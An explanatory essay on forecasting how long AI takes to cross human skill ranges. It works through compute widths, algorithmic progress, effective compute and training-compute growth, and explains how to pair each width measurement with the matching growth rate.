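# Counting algorithmic progress when estimating how long AI takes to cross the human skill range

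## Compute widths, growth rates and crossing times

Forecasters often want to know how long artificial intelligence (AI) will take to get from the level of an ordinary human at some task to the level of the best human. One method is to work out how many times more computation a developer needs to train a system at the higher level than at the lower one. The forecaster then divides that gap by the growth rate of the computation used to train leading AI systems, which gives a number of years.

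Developers use about four to five times as many operations each year to train their largest models, and their methods also improve, so each operation achieves more. A forecaster who counts both kinds of growth estimates a crossing time about 40 percent shorter than one who counts only the first. Whether the shorter estimate is right depends on how the forecaster measured the width of the human skill range and what kind of improvement the better methods bring.

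### Training compute and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) to fit data. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use to store fractions.

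Developers often don't publish a model's total training compute, so outsiders estimate it. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's documentation for its database of AI models, describes two methods. One is to count operations, which for a language model come to roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. The other is to multiply the hardware's running time by its speed. For example, training the image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. If the chip ran at 30 percent of its peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The counting method gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models.

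The first model took nearly 1,200 times as much compute as the second. Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm converts a factor to OOMs, so a factor of 3 is 0.48 OOMs, 4.5 is 0.65, and 1,200 is about 3.1. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way, or about half an OOM.

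The main reason to use logarithms is that capability seems to depend on how many times compute has multiplied, and hardly at all on how many operations a developer adds. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that one more unit of computing power had a tiny effect in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Yet computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement in each field, because it had grown by 38 to 145 percent a year since 1990. For language models, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a large 2020 study in which prediction error fell as a power law while compute rose by six OOMs, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by the same proportion.

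Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found something similar for capability in general. They used scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place 179 models on a single scale, without assuming anything about compute. When they plotted the results against the logarithm of training compute, capability rose in roughly a straight line:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much multiplying compute by a given factor raises capability, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Their average k is 0.168 with natural logarithms, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds as much capability as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as many extra operations. A given gap in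 capability therefore always takes the same number of OOMs to cross, but the number of extra FLOP depends on the starting point.

### Human skill ranges and their widths

A human skill range is the span of performance on a task between two stated human levels, such as the median practitioner and the best. The forecaster has to state the levels because the choice greatly changes the range. Go ratings, for instance, run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to at least 9 professional dan, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and a range that covers only professionals excludes most of those ratings. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses standard deviations instead. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a normal distribution, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median but only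 about 3 above the person ranked 50,000th.

The width of a range is the number of OOMs of training compute that separate AI at the bottom of it from AI at the top. Figures from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab allow a rough example. The lab used technical and scientific benchmarks to place groups of human test-takers on the Rosetta Stone scale as if they were models. The average human came out at 0.55, the skilled generalist at 1.54, the domain expert at 2.54 and the top performer at 4.53. At 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer who kept algorithms and data fixed would need about 2.6 OOMs more compute, nearly 400 times as much, to move a model the 1.00 points from skilled generalist to domain expert.

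That figure is uncertain. The average k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which individually give figures from 2.2 to 3.6 OOMs. The Lab also left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, so the two scales don't match exactly. Most of its estimates for human groups are based on two to four scores each.

The crossing time is the calendar time the best available AI takes to go from the bottom of the range to the top. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had reached by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's benchmarks, leading models passed the skilled generalists in early 2024 and the domain experts in 2025. A crossing can be slow because the range is wide or because compute grows slowly, so the method estimates the width and the growth rate separately.

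### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data. Many authors call it software progress. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates uses that name instead because much of the gain may come from better data, which isn't an algorithm.

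The essay explains the idea with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, on which one set of methods traces a rising line. A better set of methods shifts the line to the left. Suppose a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability. Every point on the line then moves left by 0.48 OOMs, and a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵. A developer who still uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ under the old method.

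Effective compute is the physical training compute, meaning the operations actually performed, multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe, which is a fixed set of algorithms and data. A figure for effective compute needs a stated reference recipe, just as a sum in constant dollars needs a base year.

In the equation above, a better recipe raises b. If b goes up by Δb while k stays the same, the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k), which is the leftward shift again. If a new method also raises k, making the line steeper, the gain is bigger for large training runs than for small ones, and no single multiplier describes it.

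In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues built effective compute into a formula for how a language model's error depends on its size and its data. They multiplied the parameter count and the amount of data by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, which gives effective parameters and effective data. Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × data, these two quantities together give effective compute. They credit the idea to earlier work on image recognition from 2020 and 2022. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months.

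### The formula for the crossing time

With a width and two growth rates in hand, the crossing time is a division:

T = W / (gC + gA)

W is the width in OOMs. gC is the yearly growth of physical training compute and gA is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in OOMs. A forecaster who wants to count only physical compute sets gA to zero.

Growth rates are usually given as yearly factors, which multiply. If the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.5 in a year while methods become 3 times as efficient, each operation in the new run is worth 3 of last year's, so effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. The logarithms of the factors add, so the growth rate is 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13 OOMs a year. It is easy to add the raw factors by mistake, which gives 7.5, or 0.88 OOMs a year, a quarter of an OOM too low.

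Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billionfold rise in effective compute, or 4.3 + 6 = 10.3 OOMs. They treat this as a stylized picture and caution that they did not directly observe a 22,000-fold saving anywhere in their data.

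The input of 4.5 is the middle of the four to five times a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 as a summary of the trend, and the input of 3 is rounded from the estimate in the same language-model paper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) instead reports that compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year, and Redwood Research puts the growth of effective compute at about 15 times a year, or 1.2 OOMs. If a source gives a doubling time, dividing 0.30 by that time in years gives OOMs a year, so a doubling every 5.2 months is 0.7 OOMs a year.

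The formula assumes that both rates stay constant throughout the crossing. If either rate changes, T is the number of years the yearly gains take to add up to W.

### Davidson's takeoff report

The reasoning follows Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Davidson wanted to know how much time will pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. People in the field call this period the takeoff. His starting point was an identity for the largest training run:

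effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The last two terms multiply to physical compute, so their growth rates sum to gC, and the growth of software is gA.

Davidson measured the distance to cover as an "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100 percent of the tasks than AI that can do 20 percent. His best guess was 4 OOMs, and he considered about 1 to 8 plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that the gap might need two more improvements of that size, which suggests 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and measured intelligence in humans and animals suggested about 2. If the hardest tasks require training on work that unfolds over months, the gap could exceed 5. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a mostly approving review, called such considerations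 "hand-wavy", and Davidson described the gap as very uncertain.

This gap runs across tasks, from the fifth of cognitive work that AI can do first to all of it, whereas a human skill range runs across people who do the same task. AI can beat every human at one job while it is still useless at another, so 4 OOMs across the economy is weak evidence of the distance between a median programmer and a top one. Davidson distinguished the two, and listed the decades that AI needed to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts as a reason to doubt his own short estimates. One possible reply he gave was that AI crosses the range of professional players much faster than the full range, which includes amateurs.

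Davidson first estimated the speed with a toy model that ignored any help from AI in research. Rising investment would add about 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year at first, then about 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing 4 OOMs takes 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. Software contributed only 0.14 OOMs a year to this average, because he had efficiency doubling every 2.2 years, on what he called a conservative assumption about past progress. If efficiency instead tripled every year (0.48 OOMs) and everything else stayed the same, the average would rise to about 0.84 OOMs a year and the takeoff would last about five years.

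Davidson's fuller model, a simulation of the economy, gave shorter times. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully first lengthened the takeoff to about 12 years. It fell to about 5 years when he let AI automate part of the work on software and chips and raise the economic output that pays for training runs. Automation makes the growth rates climb during the crossing, which a formula with constant rates leaves out. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times, the median takeoff was about 3 years, partly because the typical gap in those draws was 3.3 OOMs.

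### One width at two rates

If a human skill range is 2 OOMs wide, AI at the top needs 100 times the training compute of AI at the bottom. Physical compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year, so it crosses the range in about 3.1 years (2 / 0.65). Effective compute grows by 1.13 OOMs a year, so it crosses in about 1.8 years (2 / 1.13), which is 42 percent shorter. This percentage is the same for any width W, because W cancels out of the comparison.

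The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the 2 OOMs could refer to two different quantities. They could be a hundredfold difference in compute between two models that share the same algorithms and data, or between two models released three years apart, in which case the later model also benefited from three years of better methods.

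## Matching the growth rate to the way the width was measured

If the two models share the same algorithms and data, the forecaster should divide the width by gC + gA, because developers crossing it will have better methods as well as more compute. If the later model already used better methods, those methods have already narrowed the gap, so the forecaster should divide by gC alone.

Some forecasters state the width in effective compute, which also requires gC + gA as the growth rate. Others calculate the width from the time AI took to improve, so the growth rate they assumed cancels out of the answer.

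### Fixed-recipe widths

A single training run can give a fixed-recipe width, because the algorithm stays the same while compute accumulates. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program from the AI lab DeepMind that started from random play and learned only by playing itself. After each batch of games, training improved the neural network's predictions of moves and winners, and the updated network played the next batch. On fixed hardware, the compute used is proportional to training time.

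Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on effective compute, read the learning curve of one AlphaGo Zero run by eye. The program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 2,400 at hour 15 to about 4,000 at hour 40. Greenblatt places 2,400 near the 1,000th best human and 4,000 somewhat above the best. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* put Ke Jie, then the strongest human player, at about 3,700. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a 200-point lead gives a 75 percent chance of winning. With a 1,600-point lead, as between 2,400 and 4,000, the stronger player would lose about one game in 10,000.

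The hours grew by a factor of 2.7, so the width is 0.43 OOMs. Dividing by 1.13 OOMs a year gives a crossing time of about four and a half months. Dividing by 0.65 instead would give nearly eight months, the time the crossing would take if developers kept using the 2017 methods and only added compute.

Greenblatt doubts that the range is so narrow, because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast. A run usually lowers its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) over time, and performance tends to jump when the rate drops. A snapshot at hour 15 is therefore weaker than the final network from a run planned to end then. The best network size also depends on the compute budget, and one run has only one size. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. A proper measurement would compare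 separate runs, each with the best settings for its budget, but Greenblatt had no such figures.

Greenblatt estimated that the range from 2400 to 4000 covers about 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) of human ability, if Go has between 100,000 and a million players. Taken at face value, the run implies a little over 4 SDs per OOM. He settled on 2 to 4, and thought the figure might be closer to 1 for a program that can't search ahead while it plays. At 1 SD per OOM, the range would be 1.9 OOMs wide and take about 20 months to cross. These doubts change the width a lot but don't affect which growth rate to divide it by.

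*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) uses brain data to make a much rougher fixed-recipe estimate, based on how much neuron counts would have to vary to explain all the differences in human intelligence. Cortical neuron counts have an SD of up to 17 percent. Brain volume, which roughly tracks neuron count, explains at least 5 percent of the variance in test scores. For neuron count to explain all of it, its SD would have to be about 4.5 times as large (1/√0.05), or 76 percent. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above the average and have 5.9 times as many of these "effective" neurons. A transformer with six times the parameters also needs about six times the data, so training it takes 36 times the compute, a difference of roughly 1.5 OOMs.

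The learning method is the same at both ends of this range by construction, so the divisor is again 1.13 and the crossing takes about 1.3 years. tickybob calls the calculation a toy model. One commenter pointed out that it relies on a normal distribution far into the tail. If the biological causes of intelligence multiply instead of add, the distribution has a longer tail and the greatest geniuses are further from the median. IQ scores can't show which distribution is right, because test publishers rescale them to fit a normal curve.

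### Widths in effective compute

Greenblatt's more general estimate uses exams that both humans and language models have taken. He converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs above or below the average test-taker and took the difference. GPT-4 scored 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5 on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, the college admission test. On the GRE, the graduate school admission test, it scored 1.0 SDs higher in the quantitative part and 1.4 higher in the verbal part. He rounded the overall gain to about 1 SD.

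GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of GPT-4's physical compute. OpenAI probably also made it smaller than the best size for its budget, to keep it cheap to run, so Greenblatt put the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. That suggests about 1 SD per OOM. His best guess is 1.2 SDs per OOM, partly because the correlation between brain size and IQ points to a higher figure, perhaps 2 to 6.

At 1 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, the 5 SDs between the median and the best of 2 million professionals span 4.2 to 5 OOMs. These are OOMs of effective compute, so the forecaster divides by the growth rate of effective compute and gets 3.7 to 4.4 years. Dividing by the growth rate of physical compute alone gives 6.4 to 7.7 years, because it assumes that developers must get every OOM by buying more chips and electricity.

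Greenblatt also gives a version based on rank, in which each OOM moves an AI up the ranking of human professionals by a factor of 20. At that rate, going from the millionth best to the best takes 4.6 OOMs. The agreement between the two versions is only mild support, since both come from his judgment and he meant the factor of 20 to apply within roughly the top quarter of a profession. He expects the rank version to predict progress better near the very top, because AI has historically taken longer to pass the best humans than a constant number of SDs per OOM would suggest.

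The choice of exam matters more. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scores at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a gain of 2.6 SDs. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 without image input got the same score, so an estimate based only on that exam would show no progress. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models with 1,255 trainee plastic surgeons on a 2021 exam. GPT-3.5 answered 51 percent of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 answered 78 percent correctly and reached the 97th, a gain of 3.8 SDs. Based on this exam alone, 5 SDs would take 1.3 to 2 OOMs.

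Percentiles also depend on who else took the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) relays Martinez's 2023 criticism of the bar exam figure, which is that OpenAI's model did so well partly because it was compared with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were retaking it, and these repeat takers score well below the usual test-taker. A different comparison group would shift both models' percentiles, and possibly the distance between them. Greenblatt also measures SDs among people who take general exams and then applies them to ability within a profession, an approximation he calls messy.

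He found a similar rate in OpenAI's later reasoning models. From o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, each step brought about 1 SD on competitive programming and on the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Each step probably also took about ten times as much effective compute, but here he counts only the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A width measured this way should be divided by the growth rate of reinforcement-learning compute rather than by 1.13, which describes a different quantity. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests that companies began scaling up reinforcement-learning compute very quickly in 2024 and can't keep up that pace once it makes up most of their training compute.

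Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized "counting the OOMs" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high school student. GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times more physical compute than GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner added 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. At 1.13 OOMs a year, that range takes 4.0 to 5.3 years to cross. His best guess was that developers would add about 5 OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, enough for another jump of the same size by the end of 2027.

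The school ages are impressions, and Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is flawed. His width also omits some of the differences between the models. GPT-4 benefited from training on human feedback, prompts that make the model reason step by step, and the use of tools, which he calls "unhobbling". He listed these gains separately because he considered them too hard to convert into effective compute. They can be large. In one experiment, human raters liked a small model trained on feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Anyone who uses the 4.5 to 6 OOMs to predict another jump from preschooler to high school student therefore also assumes another round of unhobbling.

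### Dated-model gaps

The compute gap between models of different dates is easy to calculate from published estimates. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by the estimate Aschenbrenner uses. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, based on its training hardware and how long OpenAI ran it. The ratio is 70, or 1.85 OOMs. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, so 1.85 OOMs is the gap between those two skill levels when measured using models of different dates.

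Dividing 1.85 by 0.65 gives 2.8 years, almost exactly the time between the two releases in mid-2020 and March 2023. This match doesn't independently test the growth rate, since both models belong to the trend that the rate summarizes. Dividing by 1.13, the rate that includes better methods, gives 1.6 years, which is more than a year too short because it counts the improvement in methods twice. OpenAI's methods improved between the two models, so GPT-4 needed less compute, and the gap of 1.85 already reflects that reduction.

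Epoch AI ran into the same effect when it estimated the training compute of models whose developers say little about their training. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and compute of models with known compute, then used the curve to estimate the compute of the others. It didn't use the curve for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models. Because of algorithmic progress, that model had probably used less compute than the curve would give for its scores.

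The relation between the two kinds of gap follows from the growth rates. Suppose that the largest training run today produces a model at the bottom of the human skill range, and that the largest run T years from now produces one at the top. Physical compute grows by gC × T OOMs in that time, and this is the dated-model gap. Effective compute grows by (gC + gA) × T OOMs, and this is the fixed-recipe width, because a developer who stuck to today's methods would have to make up the whole difference with physical compute. Dividing the first expression by the second removes T:

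W(dated) = W(fixed) × gC / (gC + gA)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the fraction is 0.58. A fixed-recipe width of 2 OOMs then corresponds to a dated-model gap of 1.16 OOMs, and the true crossing time is 1.77 years.

| | Divided by gC (0.65) | Divided by gC + gA (1.13) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-recipe width, 2.00 OOMs | 3.06 years, 73 percent too long | 1.77 years, correct |
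| Dated-model gap, 1.16 OOMs | 1.77 years, correct | 1.02 years, 42 percent too short |

Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could end up a factor of three apart if they made opposite mistakes.

The fraction applies only when physical compute grew at the usual rate between the two models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are an exception, because OpenAI used ten times more compute after a year or less. For such a pair, the forecaster can add back the algorithmic progress made in the meantime:

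W(fixed) = W(dated) + gA × years between the models

If a full year separates the two models' methods, this gives 1 + 0.48, or about 1.5 OOMs, which is the top of Greenblatt's range for their difference in effective compute. The bottom of his range, 1 OOM, is the physical gap with no allowance for a year of better methods. The choice has a big effect on his result. If 1 SD took 1.5 OOMs, the range from the median professional to the best of 2 million would be 7.5 OOMs and take 6.6 years to cross.

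The same correction changes a comparison in tickybob's post, which describes its 1.5 OOMs between the median human and the greatest genius as slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The 1.5 OOMs assumes a fixed training recipe, but the 1.85 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4 leaves out the algorithmic progress made between the two models. Adding 2.8 years of that progress brings the gap to about 3.2 OOMs, or 2.8 OOMs if GPT-4's methods date from 2022, when OpenAI says it finished the main part of the training. When both are measured with a fixed recipe, the human range in the toy model is about half as wide as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

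Aschenbrenner estimated a similar total from prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, even though a bigger training budget normally goes with a bigger model that costs more to run. He inferred that better algorithms had supplied about half of the increase in effective compute, which would make the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 3.7 OOMs. He called the calculation naive because some methods make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

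### Widths inferred from elapsed time

Some widths are first measured as a length of time. A forum post from 2026 estimated that ten times more effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The author first observed that a typical AI benchmark goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about a year, with most taking between 6 and 24 months. The author then converted the year to 1 OOM by assuming that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year.

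For the human half of the argument, the author used IQ tests. Publishers of some tests calculate how the chance of answering each question correctly rises with the test-taker's IQ. Going from a 10 percent chance to a 90 percent chance typically takes about 50 points. The author treated this as equivalent to a benchmark going from unsolved to solved, and so equated 50 points with 1 OOM. Most people fall within 45 points (3 SDs) of the average. That is a range of 90 points, which corresponds to 1.8 OOMs, or about 2.

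Suppose the assumed growth rate is r instead of 1. A benchmark then takes r OOMs to solve, and the human range is 1.8 × r OOMs wide. To get a crossing time, the forecaster divides by r again:

T = (1.8 × r) / r = 1.8 years

With r at 1.13 the range is 2.0 OOMs wide, and with r at 0.65 it is 1.2 OOMs wide, but the crossing takes 1.8 years in both cases. The choice between physical and effective compute therefore doesn't change the estimate. It is a mistake to divide the published 2 OOMs by a rate other than the one used to calculate it. Dividing by 0.65 gives 3.1 years, and the extra time comes entirely from the mismatch between the two rates.

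The answer does depend on the year per benchmark and the 50 points per question, and both are open to doubt. The year depends partly on the people who write benchmarks, because they choose how widely the questions vary in difficulty and nobody publishes a test that models already pass. Leading models' scores on whole IQ tests have also risen more slowly, from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, 90 points take 4.5 to 6 years. The author thinks whole tests understate progress, because models are much better at some kinds of question than at others and the weak spots hold down the total. The post gives a range of 25 to 100 points per OOM, so at 1 OOM a year the crossing would take 0.9 to 3.6 years.

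The AI Futures Project uses elapsed time in a similar way. Its forecasting model requires an estimate of how fast AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, as effective compute grows. The team estimated this from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. Converting years into OOMs is useful here because effective compute grows at different rates during the simulation. If AI crossed a range in two years while effective compute grew by 1.13 OOMs a year, the range is 2.26 OOMs wide. If growth later doubled, AI would cross an equally wide range in one year. The result depends on the ratio between the old and new growth rates, so an error that changes both by the same factor still cancels.

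Greenblatt suggests measuring everything in years of progress at the normal pace instead of in OOMs. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers. Five years' worth of progress would then cover two and a half gaps of that size. But the forecaster has to account for acceleration. If AI crossed the same gap in one year while already helping its developers work three times faster than normal, the gap is three normal years wide, and five years' worth of progress covers only 1.7 such gaps.

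### When compute and algorithms grow out of proportion

A forecaster who projects from a dated-model gap assumes that compute and algorithms will keep growing in the same ratio as between the two models. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times, algorithms supply 42 percent of the growth in effective compute. In Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-2 to GPT-4, they supply 22 to 33 percent. That period includes OpenAI's move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about a year and used nearly two orders of magnitude more compute, a jump he describes as unusual.

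As a result, the two correct pairings give different answers for his range. The physical gap of 3.5 to 4 OOMs, divided by 0.65, gives 5.4 to 6.1 years. The effective gap of 4.5 to 6 OOMs, divided by 1.13, gives 4.0 to 5.3 years. The effective gap is the better guide, because using it doesn't assume that the mix of compute and algorithms over the next few years will match the mix from 2019 to 2023.

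The problem could get worse if compute growth slows. Suppose it falls by half, to 0.33 OOMs a year, while algorithmic progress stays at 0.48. AI then crosses a fixed-recipe width of 2 OOMs in 2.5 years. Dividing the matching dated-model gap of 1.16 OOMs by 0.33 gives 3.5 years, which is 42 percent too long.

Algorithmic progress might not stay at 0.48 in that case, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes the connection with a standard economic model of research:

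dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the multiplier that algorithms apply to physical compute, and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This growth rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

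If developers always spend the same share of their compute on experiments, algorithmic progress settles at a fixed ratio to compute growth. Halving compute growth eventually halves algorithmic progress too, and the dated-model gap again gives the right crossing time, 3.5 years. But just after a slowdown, algorithms would still be improving at close to the old rate, so the dated-model gap would give too long a crossing time.

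The model also assumes that research depends on compute and not on the number or skill of the researchers, which the paper defends as plausible and convenient. But if AI takes over much of the research, algorithmic progress could speed up while compute grows as before. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress toward AI that can do almost everything. If gA doubled to 0.95 and gC stayed at 0.65, AI would cross 2 OOMs in 1.2 years, while the dated-model gap would still suggest 1.8 years.

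A forecaster can avoid the assumption by first converting the dated-model gap to a fixed-recipe width, using the rate of algorithmic progress from the period between the two models. The forecaster then divides that width by the sum of the expected future rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the conversion turns a gap of 1.85 OOMs into a width of about 3.2. If compute growth then halved while algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, AI would cross a range of that width in about 4 years. Dividing the original gap by the new rate of compute growth would give 5.6 years.

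## How fast physical training compute is growing

Both ways of converting a width need a value for gC, the yearly growth of physical training compute. The usual figure, 4 to 5 times a year, comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

### The 2024 study

Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the training compute of "notable" models, meaning those that were highly cited, set a record on a recognized benchmark, were historically important or had many users. The data ran from 2010 to May 2024 and included three times as many compute estimates as its 2022 analysis, which had found that compute grew by a factor of about 4 each year. Epoch AI also fitted trends to narrower groups of models and shorter periods, and the growth rates varied.

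| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 | 0.72 |
| Ten largest at release | after 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 | 0.62 |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 | 0.98 |
| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 | 0.70 |
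| OpenAI's largest | from 2017 | 5 | 3 to 10 | 0.70 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | from 2012 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 0.70 |
| Meta AI's largest | from 2015 | 7 | 5 to 10 | 0.85 |

The 9.5x a year for language models is an outlier because their training compute started small and only caught up with that of the largest other AI systems around mid-2020. After that, training compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year.

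The rate for the ten largest models of any kind depends on some judgment calls. Growth slowed around 2018, perhaps because earlier experiments had not used the full capacity of existing hardware, while going much beyond 10²² FLOP required dedicated clusters. Epoch AI also left out two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year, because these two huge early runs make later growth look slower.

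The rows agree partly because they share models, and most of them include GPT-4. A stricter test uses only data from before GPT-3, when training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest. Projecting those rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls inside that range, but the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom.

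On its trends page, last updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the five largest language models since 2020 has grown by a factor of 5 a year. The 90 percent interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the first three for the largest models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of chips by 1.41. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent.

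The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI got 4.2 when it fitted a trend to total compute directly. The figures differ because some models lack data on one factor and some on another. The fraction of peak speed may also have risen by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

Runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way, and a developer who starts later can use the better ones. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must settle on chips and methods at the start. Starting L years before the release gives L years of computing, but with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is their combined growth rate. The effective compute of the finished model is then proportional to

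L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. If methods improve 3 times a year and chips deliver 1.35 times more performance per dollar each year, g is ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40. The best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also the median estimate of Epoch AI, which uses the same two inputs and gives an interval of about 6 to 14 months.

Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute falls from 5 to 3.6 times a year (gC falls from 0.70 to 0.55 OOMs). Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several data centers.

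### What counts as training compute

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large dataset, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count both stages as the final training run but exclude experiments, models the company never releases and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model).

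Counting only final training runs leaves out most of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Final runs took an estimated 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent over roughly the following year. These shares would probably be higher if measured in FLOP instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

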